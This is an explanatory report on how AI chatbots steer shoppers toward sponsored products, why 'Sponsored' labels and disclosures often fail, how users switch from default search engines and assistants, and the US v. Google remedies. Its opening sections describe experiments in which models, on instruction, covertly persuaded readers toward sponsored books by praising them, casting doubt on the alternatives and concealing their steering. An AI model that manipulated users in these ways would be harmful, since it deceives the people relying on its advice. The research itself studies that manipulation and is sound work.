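Most people don't notice when a chatbot steers them toward sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label does little to protect them once the chatbot argues for the product. The best evidence comes from a shopping experiment with e-books. Experiments on human advisers suggest that disclosure can backfire. However, a recent study of political chatbots found that a more specific warning helped.

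### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly made a random one in five of the books they saw "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. The researchers preregistered their two experiments, recording their predictions and methods in advance.

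In January 2026, some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It answered each request with a swipeable row of five books, with the sponsored book first. One version of the chatbot showed only the catalog's descriptions. In another, the system prompt included the instruction "your task is to strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products".

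In February, the researchers tested two variations of the persuasive chatbot. One group got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted product. For another group, the researchers told the model to hide its persuasion.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
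| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference to that share when the sponsored books were only listed first. When the chatbot also tried to persuade people, the share rose by 34 percentage points, so at least a third of the readers took a sponsored book they would otherwise have passed over. The chatbot's wording therefore mattered far more than the chat format or the order of the books.

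The models wrote 67 more words, on average, about a sponsored book than about the others. They praised it, linked it to the reader's tastes and added caveats about its competitors. Outright false claims were rare. Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the model expressed doubts about the other books or described them in a flat, cursory way. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. But it may help explain why labels had so little effect, since much of the persuasion may come from how the model describes the other four books, and a label marks only the sponsored one.

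As in the sponsored-flight tests, the models were following instructions that real operators may not give. The prompts without labels also stated that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made the models more likely to comply. By contrast, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that operators' official documents in May described clearly labeled ads in real assistants, and that OpenAI stated that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

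The carousel also limits what we can learn from the experiment about default assistants. All five books remained available, so a reader who distrusted the chatbot could swipe to another. The small effect of placement here therefore doesn't contradict the Alexa battery experiment, in which the first offer influenced what people bought.

### Why so few people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether the recommendations had seemed biased. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought were favored from a list of all the books they had seen. Their detection score was the share of their picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

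The average score under persuasion was only 17.9%, mainly because few people suspected anything. The 22.3% who reported bias picked correctly 80% of the time (0.223 × 0.80 ≈ 0.18). In the search group, 11.7% reported bias but did little better than chance in their picks, so some people will apparently suspect bias whatever they see.

The question was about bias, so someone who read the labels and reasonably decided that the chatbot was being open about its sponsors would have scored zero. The labeled group's score of 35.1% therefore does not mean that the other 65% overlooked the labels.

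Concealing the steering reduced sponsored choices by a third, but they were still twice as common as chance would predict. Only 14.6% of users who faced concealed steering noticed bias, which was not significantly more than in the groups without persuasion. An operator that wanted to avoid complaints could therefore conceal its steering, which would lose it some sales but make it very hard to catch.

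Older experiments had similar results. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to steer people toward one of two products without their noticing (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*). Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalized product mentions into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, also known as "Ads that Talk Back"). Their 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads.

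Even with a disclosure, 49% of participants did not notice any ads. Many noticed the products but didn't think of them as advertising. Participants rated answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. Very few clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about its ads instead, which is a poor safeguard if the operator has instructed the model not to discuss them.

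People are much better at noticing steering when they have something to compare the answer with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 frequent chatbot users about 11 manipulative patterns, showing them a manipulative answer beside a neutral one for each. In one scenario, a user asked what color of light would help them sleep, and the chatbot added a list of night lights to buy. Thirty-one participants recognized this as manipulative, and only one of them preferred the answer with the products.

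This high rate is probably weak evidence about everyday shopping. The interviewers asked directly about manipulation, and the user in the scenario hadn't asked for a product. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book expects it to recommend one, so the recommendation raises no suspicion. Participants were also worse at spotting behavior that resembled ordinary politeness, and only 17 of the 34 recognized excessive flattery. Some were concentrating on the task, and others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. All were under 30, and those who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at spotting manipulation.

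### Would readers rather have a dollar?

Salvi and colleagues also tried to measure how much people valued the books they had chosen. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. After they had decided, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

| What participants used | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning about the sponsors |
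|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The groups did not differ significantly in the first decision. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar. One could also argue that the steering did little harm, since the persuaded readers valued their books about as much as everyone else did.

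That is probably true for this experiment. In a pilot study, almost everyone gave up their book for $2, so few people can have lost much by getting a different one. Each sponsored book was also one of the five closest matches to the reader's request in a catalog of popular titles.

But the measure compares the chosen book with a dollar, and the loss from steering depends on the book the reader would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a reader would value their favorite at $1.80 and the sponsored book at $1.20. They would keep either book rather than take the dollar, so the measure would miss the 60 cents they lost. It would also miss any loss to a reader who valued both books at less than a dollar. It detects a loss only if steering moves a reader from a book they value at more than $1 to one they value at less.

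Participants also decided whether to keep the book before reading it, and a glowing description can raise expectations of a novel without making it any better. Nobody paid for their book, so the experiment couldn't detect overpayment, the main harm in the earlier example of a $950 flight. Similar keep rates are therefore weak evidence that steering would be harmless for flights, loans or insurance.

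When participants learned about the sponsors, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups. In the group with open persuasion, about 152 people had kept their book at first, and 26 of them then took the dollar. Some may have decided that the book wasn't worth it, and others may have resented the manipulation. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

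Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the steering either, or given an operator a reason to stop it. Participants rated their overall experience with the chatbot 4.16 out of 5 with or without persuasion, compared with 3.85 for search.

### How disclosure can backfire

Research on human advisers suggests some reasons labels might fail. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of jars of coins with help from better-informed advisers. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with more.

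Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset how much they expect people to discount their advice, and because giving a warning may make them feel less guilty. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found that disclosure also hurt people guessing house prices.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice to roll for prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers gained only if people chose the worse one. When those advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they were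 reluctant to imply that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to follow it if they could choose in private or had time to think.

Some of this probably matters less with an assistant. Users may not mind offending a chatbot, and a model has no conscience that a warning could ease. Salvi and colleagues found that the models used nearly the same tactics with and without labels, although they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But the people who write the system prompt may feel free to push users harder once the app carries a label.

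Biased advice is still hard to discount. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, explains that a disclosure works only if people can estimate how far the conflict has distorted the advice and then correct for it. People find it hard to ignore even numbers they know are irrelevant. In one experiment Cain cites, people's guesses about the date of Attila the Hun's defeat moved toward a number they had just worked out from their own phone number. An assistant's user faces a further problem, because a "Sponsored" label on a $950 flight doesn't reveal that a $500 one exists.

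Other experiments have found that disclosure improves advice, for example when people get feedback or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. If a doctor sincerely believes in a sponsor's drug, there is no lie for patients to detect. The same is true when an assistant never shows a user the other flights.

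A second opinion may help more than a label. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to biased advice when they received unbiased advice at the same time. But this seemed to work only if they knew which adviser had the conflict of interest and the bias was obvious. Participants in Shi's interviews had a similar advantage because they saw a neutral answer next to the manipulative one.

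### What a better warning might say

The strongest evidence that disclosure helps comes from politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Without any disclosure, it moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points), presumably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Views moved by only 6.3 points in a group that also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

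In this study, disclosure cut the chatbot's influence by about half. The labels and warning in the book experiment had a much smaller effect. Sponsored choices exceeded chance by 41 points without them and by about 36 with them, a reduction of 14%. The margin of error ranges from a 37% reduction to a slight increase. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

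The difference could come from how the warnings were worded. Book buyers learned only that the chatbot would promote some products, while the political warning quoted its instructions. But people may also have more reason to resist a political campaign than a novel that sounds enjoyable. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show shoppers the assistant's sales instructions. Even if that worked, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect could fade as people get used to such warnings.

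Labels might still discourage operators from steering, even if they don't change what users choose that day. In the flight example, steering earned the operator $52.50, and each user who left cost it $300. If half of those who noticed bias left, the noticing rates from the book experiment would imply an expected loss of $33 without labels and $60 with them, so steering would be profitable only without labels. This calculation is rough because people who are warned of bias may be less likely to leave than people who discover it themselves. But participants who read the political chatbot's instructions judged the campaign more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it.

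Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That conclusion depends on clients being willing to change advisers.

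## Do users switch away from a default?

Few people change a default search engine on their own, and few pick a different one when shown a choice screen. But in one experiment, about a third of the Google users who were paid to switch to Bing kept using it after the payments ended. Almost all the evidence concerns search engines and browsers. Assistants could be harder to leave because they store more about the user, or easier because people can use several at once.

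### Four reasons to keep a default

Someone who keeps a default may really prefer it. They may never think about the setting, or they may want to change it but find that too much trouble. Or they may wrongly believe that the alternative is worse, because they have never tried it. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, combine these reasons in a formula for the share of people who use the alternative:

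share = (1 − φ) × S(q − σ(1 − δ)).

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention to the setting. S is the fraction of everyone else who would choose the alternative, and it rises with q, how much better they believe the alternative is. The one-time hassle of switching is σ, and δ is the weight people give the next two weeks relative to the current two. If δ is 0.99, a one-time $10 hassle is equivalent to losing only 10 cents every two weeks, so a few taps in a settings menu shouldn't deter anyone with a clear preference.

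The remedy depends on why people keep Google. If they keep it because it is better, only a better rival will win them over, and forcing them to switch would hurt them. If switching is too much trouble, simpler settings would help. A screen that makes people choose would reach those who never think about the setting, but people with mistaken beliefs about the alternative would still pick the name they know, so they need to try the alternative.

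Switching used to be much harder. In the 1990s, downloading another browser was slow. Chen and Schwartz (2025) write in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* that Internet Explorer's share rose that decade from 20% to 90% at internet providers that made it the default, and from 20% to 30% at others. Today, changing the search engine in Chrome takes four to six steps, according to *Consultation* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

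### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer and tracked their searches for two months with a browser extension. The final sample had 1,461 people, about 96% of whom used Google at the start. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into groups.

One group of Google users had to choose a default search engine and got step-by-step help setting it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing, so inattention and the effort of switching explain little of why Google users stay with Google. When Bing users had to choose, 14% switched to Google. Choice screens on every device could therefore increase Google's share.

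A second group could earn money by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to choose a default without payment. During the two weeks, Bing's share was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people therefore had little preference between Bing and Google, while others strongly preferred Google.

Of those who switched for the payment, 33% stayed with Bing. Among everyone offered the payment, including those who turned it down, Bing's share was 22% at the end of the study, compared with 2.5% in the group that only had to choose a search engine. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference must come from the offer to try Bing. In a survey of people who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it, so habit probably played a part too.

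A third group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days, and nobody asked them to choose again. Two months later, 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. When asked why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of people never pay attention to the default and that switching costs are negligible. They also simulated several policies in a market where Bing starts with an 11% share.

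| Simulated policy | Change in Bing's share | Effect on each consumer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs | +13 points | $6 gain |
| Show a choice screen when people install Chrome | +1.3 points | Small gain |
| Make Bing the default in every browser | +39 points | $73 loss |
| Make Bing the default, then show a choice screen later | +15 points | Almost none |

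The last policy works better than an immediate choice screen because people have used both search engines by the time they choose. By a more speculative estimate, giving Bing access to Google's search data would raise the rate at which people click on Bing's results only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

The experiment also gives some evidence of how users respond when a service gets worse. The team secretly reversed the order of the results on each page for some of the people it had paid to use Bing. These people rated Bing lower, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could be due to chance, though the true drop could also be as large as 9 points.

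An operator loses less by steering if dissatisfied users stay. In the earlier flight example, suppose users notice steering as often as readers noticed the chatbot's open, unlabeled persuasion in the book experiment. If a third of those who notice never consider switching and the rest leave, the operator loses about $44 per steered user, less than the $52.50 it gains. The loss would be larger if noticing the bias made people pay attention to the setting.

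The participants were people who take surveys for money, so they may respond more than others to a $1 offer. The active-choice group had only 149 Google users, and the two-day group had only 136. The experiment also left out phones, where switching may be harder. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes a study that includes phones, with fifteen test conditions across desktops and iPhones. Some iPhone users choose from a list that puts Google last or leaves it out, and others must keep a new search engine for at least a week. The researchers were still collecting data in September 2025.

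### Who sees a choice screen?

Governments have tried several ways to weaken Google's default position on Android phones. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares Google's market share before and after three of these changes with its share in countries where nothing changed. The published estimates differ from those in Decarolis and colleagues' 2023 working paper, but in both versions the change in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) had a much smaller effect than the other two.

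| Place | What changed | Google's loss (2023 estimate) | Google's loss (2025 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | New Android devices showed a choice screen | Under 2 points | Under 1 point |
| Russia | New and existing Android devices showed a choice screen | About 7 points | Over 10 points |
| Turkey | Phone makers could choose another default, with no choice screen | About 12 points | Over 10 points |

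The European screen appeared only when people set up a new device, while Russia's also appeared on phones already in use. In the working paper, Decarolis and colleagues estimate that Google would have lost about 3 points in Europe if every Android device had shown the screen. Wider coverage therefore explains only part of the gap with Russia, where people could choose Yandex, a popular local search engine.

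The result in Turkey is better evidence that people keep a default than that they switch away from one. After regulators changed Google's contracts there, Huawei made Yandex the default on its phones, and many Huawei customers used Yandex.

At first, Google auctioned three of the four places on the European screen to rivals. It later made the places free and listed up to twelve search engines, but Decarolis and colleagues found no significant effect from this change.

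Design and coverage seem to have mattered more for browsers. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily Firefox use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries. Starting 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would have been without the screens, but only 12% higher on Android.

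Apple showed its browser choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari, while Android showed its version mainly on new devices. Apple later removed the "Not Now" button, made people view the full list and put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. On most Android phones, Chrome stayed there even if the user had picked another browser. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw the screen. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data.

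In *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, Vasquez Duque (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from market-share data. He estimates that the new EU rules cut Google's share of searches by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.80 points. An earlier European choice screen reduced Internet Explorer's share by about 2 points. He argues that most people choose what they already use, and that better designs look promising in surveys because participants are paid to read them.

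The two studies can be reconciled, because a choice screen can greatly expand a small rival's business without threatening the leader. If 1% of iPhone users had Firefox, an increase of 113% would bring that share to 2.1%, and many of the new users probably left Safari rather than Chrome. Vasquez Duque also missed much of the later growth because his data end in early 2025. Akesson and colleagues estimate that the increase on iPhones was 64% in the eleventh month and 98% in the thirteenth.

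Companies that benefit from choice screens report similar gains. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* says that people who choose Firefox on a screen are five times as likely to keep using it. This could reflect a real preference, but choosing Firefox also makes it their default, so inertia favors it too. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes privacy, told the CMA that people chose it about 40% more often on the newer EU screen than on the older Android one.

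The CMA says a large majority of people in Britain who see Android's choice screen still choose Google. In September 2026, the regulator proposed a stricter version that would ask people again every year and could list AI assistants alongside search engines (*Google Faces UK Push To Put AI Assistants on Android*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). People could also try a service for at least a week (*Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, Rijo, 2026). Results from paying people to try Bing support offering a trial, but fewer people may start one without payment.

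### Would it help to make a weaker rival the default?

If people keep whatever they get, a regulator could give the default to a smaller company. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, explains how this could leave consumers worse off than the leader's own default. In his model, a person's benefit from search engine i is

Vᵢ + ηXᵢ − hαᵢ − (t × distance) − (σ if i is not the default).

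V is the quality of the technology, X is the search engine's market share, and η is how much the search engine's quality improves as more people use it. The search engine chooses α, its level of advertising, and h is the rate at which users dislike advertising. Distance is how far the search engine is from the person's tastes, and t is how much those tastes matter.

Suppose the leader's technology is worth $1 more, switching costs everyone 50 cents, t and h are 1, and η is 0.5. The simplest version of the model then gives these results.

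| Default | Leader's share | People who pay to switch | Average loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0% | $0 |
| Leader | 80% | 20% | $0.20 |
| Weaker rival | 60% | 60% | $0.28 |

Making the rival the default forces the leader to show fewer ads, which helps consumers. But most people still prefer the leader, and the effort of switching back to it outweighs this benefit.

The result assumes that one default covers the whole market, that everyone faces the same switching cost and that people know how good each search engine is. If the weaker rival is the default on only one small browser, consumers as a whole can gain, because the leader has to compete harder everywhere. A default can also help a new company enter the market.

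Chen and Schwartz assume instead that people differ only in how hard they find switching. If more people find it hard than easy, making the leader the default is worse for consumers than making its rival the default. They also find that splitting the default equally between the two companies can hurt consumers, because each company then exploits the people who are least likely to leave. A choice screen is best for consumers in the short run, but it may leave the weaker company with too few users to improve its product.

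In neither model can people discover that a rival is better than they thought. Allcott and colleagues include this benefit and still estimate that making Bing the default everywhere would cause a $73 annual loss, unless people later had to choose a search engine.

### Are assistants harder to leave than search engines?

In *preset defaults*, Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect preset defaults to spread to chatbots. None of the experiments above tested an assistant, but assistants have several features that could make their users less likely to switch.

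An assistant that remembers a user's home airport, clothing sizes and budget can give better answers than an equally capable one that doesn't. A user who switches has to teach the new assistant all of this again. Even a little effort could keep many people from leaving if they are as close to indifferent as the Google users who tried Bing for $1. A short trial may also work less well than it did for Bing, because the new assistant won't have had time to learn about the user.

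Agents are also harder to switch if they can use a person's email, calendar and stored passwords. Someone who changes agents has to connect each account to the new one and decide whether to trust another company with it.

If only the phone maker's assistant can use the wake word or button, anyone who prefers a rival has to open an app for every request. If that takes an extra five seconds, someone who makes ten requests a day loses about five hours a year. A choice screen wouldn't remove this delay unless the wake word or button also switched to the chosen assistant. Search already has a similar restriction. The CMA notes that Circle to Search, an Android feature for looking up something on the screen, works only with Google.

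ChatGPT's popularity suggests that people will look beyond a default assistant. Most of its users sought it out, but they didn't have to give up Siri or Google's assistant to do so. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, by contrast, only 6.6% of people made more than a tenth of their searches outside their default search engine. The user totals for ChatGPT and Gemini don't show how many people regularly use both.

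People who use several assistants can ask a different one without changing any settings. They are also more likely to hear about an option that one assistant left out, since the leading models in Latent Space's test seldom all agreed on a first choice. Using several assistants protects people less when an agent does the buying, because someone might ask three chatbots about headphones and still let one agent, with their card and passwords, order everything else.

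## What have courts decided about paid and preinstalled defaults?

Courts in the United States and the European Union have found that Google broke competition law to protect its search engine's place on phones, but they have not stopped it from paying to be the default. The US judgment also restricts how Google distributes Gemini. ChatGPT's place on the iPhone led to a separate lawsuit, but the claims against Apple ended in a confidential settlement before any court ruled on them.

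### Half of US searches

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over its contracts with phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and in the text ads that appear with search results. US law allows a company to have a monopoly, but not to keep it by shutting out competitors.

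About half of all US searches passed through access points that these contracts covered. Another fifth went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google was also the default. Google paid its partners $26.3 billion under the contracts in 2021. Google had estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple chose another default.

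Mehta summarized the contracts in a later ruling in the same case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Apple and Mozilla made Google the preset search engine in their browsers. Android phone makers that wanted Google's app store, Google Play, also had to take a bundle of other Google apps, including Search. They could in principle add a rival search engine, but Mehta found that the contracts were exclusive in practice. Google also shared revenue with phone makers and carriers under contracts that made the exclusivity explicit.

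Partners usually renewed these contracts without seriously considering an alternative. Google therefore received far more searches than its rivals and used the data to improve its results. Better results attracted more users and more advertising money, which helped Google pay for the next round of contracts.

Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry. This is consistent with his ruling, because exclusive contracts can help the best product stay ahead by denying rivals the searches they need in order to improve.

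### Why the judge let the payments continue

The enforcers asked Mehta to order Google to sell Chrome, to require choice screens, and to ban payments for defaults. He rejected all three in his remedies opinion of September 2, 2025.

The judge refused to ban payments for default placement because he expected a ban to harm companies other than Google and their customers. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its income from Google, and phone makers might have raised prices or cut features to make up the lost money. Google would have saved billions of dollars a year, and many partners might have kept it as the default anyway because they considered it the best search engine.

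Generative AI also made Mehta more optimistic about competition. It had played little part in the first trial, but by 2025 he considered it a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines. AI companies had enough money and technical skill to challenge Google as no ordinary search company had for decades. Mehta hoped they would bid for the defaults, and he rejected the payment ban only "for now".

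The same development led him to extend the other remedies to AI products. Google objected that the case had never been about AI. Mehta replied that chatbots connected to a search engine do much the same job as one, and that a court may forbid conduct similar to what it has already found illegal. Otherwise, Google could use its dominance in search to dominate AI assistants too.

ChatGPT's growth somewhat supports Mehta's optimism, since most of its users found it without a preset default. But ChatGPT offered something that search engines didn't, so its success doesn't show that a rival could outbid Google for the search bar or side button on a phone.

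### Google can't force phone makers to take Gemini

Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued the *Final Judgment* (2025) on December 5. It took effect on February 3, 2026, and lasts six years. The table lists the terms that matter most for assistants.

| Subject | What Google may not do | What Google may still do |
|---|---|---|
| App licenses | Require Gemini or Google Assistant in exchange for Google Play or any other app | Package Gemini with Search, if the phone maker can turn off whichever it declines |
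| Rival assistants | Pay a phone maker or carrier, or license apps to it, on condition that it refuses rivals' AI products | Compete with rivals for the same placement |
| Payments | Make payment for one access point depend on getting another | Pay for each access point separately |
| Length of contracts | Commit a partner to a placement for more than a year | Sign a new contract every year |
| Apple's features | Make payment for Safari depend on Siri or Spotlight | Pay Apple for a default in any of them |

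Google accepted that it couldn't use Google Play to force Gemini onto phones. But it wanted to be able to offer Google Maps or YouTube only to phone makers that distributed Gemini exclusively. Its lawyers argued that Gemini, unlike Google's search engine, had no market power. Judge Mehta refused to allow this because it would have let Google repeat with Gemini what it had done with search.

Google also wanted the judgment to cover only written contracts. That would have let it refuse to license Google Play to a phone maker that didn't want Search or Gemini, as long as the condition wasn't in a contract. The enforcers said Google had told them it meant to reserve this right for its search products. Google strongly denied this. Mehta concluded that such a refusal does as much harm as a written condition, and he banned both.

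The rules apply to AI products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. The Gemini app clearly qualifies, while an AI feature in Gmail or Google Photos doesn't. A Google agent that only ordered groceries might also fall outside the definition.

### Separate payments for each access point

The rule on payments could matter more than the rule on bundling, because it changes how much a rival has to offer. Suppose Google pays a phone maker $10 per phone for each of three access points (the search bar, wake word and side button), but only if it gets all three. If a rival offers $14 per phone for the side button, the phone maker would lose Google's full $30 by accepting.

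If the phone maker accepts the rival's $14 offer, it loses all $30 from Google, so the rival would have to pay more than $30 for a button that Google values at $10. Under the judgment, the phone maker can sell the button to the rival for $14 and still collect $20 from Google for the other two access points, earning $34 instead of $30. The rival now only has to beat Google's price for the button. But the judgment also allows Google to raise its offer for the button to $15 and keep all three access points.

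Mehta also wanted rivals to get regular chances to bid. Google proposed multi-year contracts that partners could leave each year without a fee. The enforcers replied that Google could still discourage partners from leaving, for instance by raising its payments every year. Mehta limited all such contracts to one year, so that competitors would know when each one expires and could prepare an offer.

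Annual contracts could hurt users by making steering more tempting, because an operator that might lose the side button next year has less future income at stake. But a phone maker that renegotiates every year can quickly drop an assistant that annoys its customers, if those customers notice the problem.

### Why Siri, Safari and Spotlight have their own rule

Apple builds Google's search engine into its own products, such as Safari, Siri and Spotlight, the search tool on iPhones and Macs. It doesn't license a bundle of Google apps, so the rules on bundling don't cover its deal with Google.

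Google may pay to be the default search engine or AI product in products such as Safari and Siri, but each default requires a separate decision. Apple could keep Google as the default in Safari, send Siri's questions to another company and still collect Google's payments for Safari. Any contract that makes Google the default must also let Apple promote rivals.

Google had suggested a looser rule that would let Apple choose, once a year, a different default for each operating system or for private browsing. Mehta instead gave Apple the same freedom as Android phone makers, for every feature on every device. Under the judgment, even two iPhones of the same model count as different devices, so Apple could in theory sell one with Google as the default and the other with a rival.

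### Search data for rival assistants

The judgment also helps rivals that lack a large search system of their own. Google must give qualified competitors a list of the web pages in its index, including when it last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. It must also share some data about how people use its search engine, but it doesn't have to reveal its ranking algorithms.

Competitors can also get search results from Google for up to 40% of their US searches in the first year and a declining share over the next four. Mehta expects them to use this time to build their own systems. OpenAI is one of three companies he named as already competing with Google or intending to, which suggests it should have little trouble qualifying.

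The remedy may have limited value for two reasons. First, competitors can request results only for searches by human users, not for "synthetic queries". An assistant often turns one request into several searches, and it isn't clear how many of those would count as searches by human users. Second, data alone may not close much of the gap with Google. Allcott and colleagues estimated only a small gain for Bing, although an AI company might use the data differently.

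The two sides still disagree about how to carry out the judgment. Google has told the court that the enforcers want measures that go beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### What the judgment leaves alone

Google can still buy every important default in the country, as long as it pays for each one separately and signs a new agreement every year. It can also favor Gemini in its own products. The enforcers asked Mehta to ban Google from favoring its own products, but he refused, partly because they had never argued that Google broke the law by making its own search engine the default in Chrome. Laptops that run Google's ChromeOS are exempt from the judgment because Chrome is an essential part of them.

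The rules against bundling apply to phones, tablets, laptops and desktop computers. They don't cover smart speakers, televisions, cars or glasses, where people may have even fewer ways to reach a second assistant. The one-year limit is worded more broadly and doesn't mention device types.

The judgment also restricts only Google. Amazon can make Alexa the only assistant on its speakers, and OpenAI can pay a phone maker for exclusive placement, unless another law prevents it. None of the judgment's terms cover what an assistant recommends once it is the default.

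### Both sides have appealed

Google appealed on January 16, 2026, and filed a 100-page brief in May, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeals on February 3, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. They want the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google broke the law but reconsider the remedies.

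The Justice Department and the states are mainly challenging the decision to let Google keep paying for defaults. In their July brief, they argued that Mehta made a legal error by rejecting a payment ban without first determining whether it was needed, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). If the appeals court agrees, it could send the question back to him. The states warn that without a ban, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

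Several outside groups support the enforcers. The American Antitrust Institute, which favors stricter enforcement, told the court that Mehta had condemned the payments in 2024 and then left them in place (*AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy*, 2026). Eight economists, lawyers and technologists made a similar argument in a brief (Knight-Georgetown Institute, *US v. Google Amicus Brief*).

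Google's appeal challenges the whole ruling. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," Google argues, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It says Apple and Mozilla chose Google because it had the best search engine, and that it did nothing wrong by also offering them good terms. Mehta agreed that Google's search engine was the best, but he found that rivals had no realistic chance of winning the contracts, partly because the contracts had kept them small.

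The effect of a payment ban depends on what phone makers would do without the money. If Apple would choose Google anyway, a ban would save Google billions of dollars and change little for users. If Apple would choose the highest bidder, a ban on Google's payments would give the default to a rival. Hovenkamp's model and the Bing experiment suggest that many users could be worse off with a weaker search engine as the default, at least at first. The enforcers' best reply is that a rival can't improve until it gets more searches.

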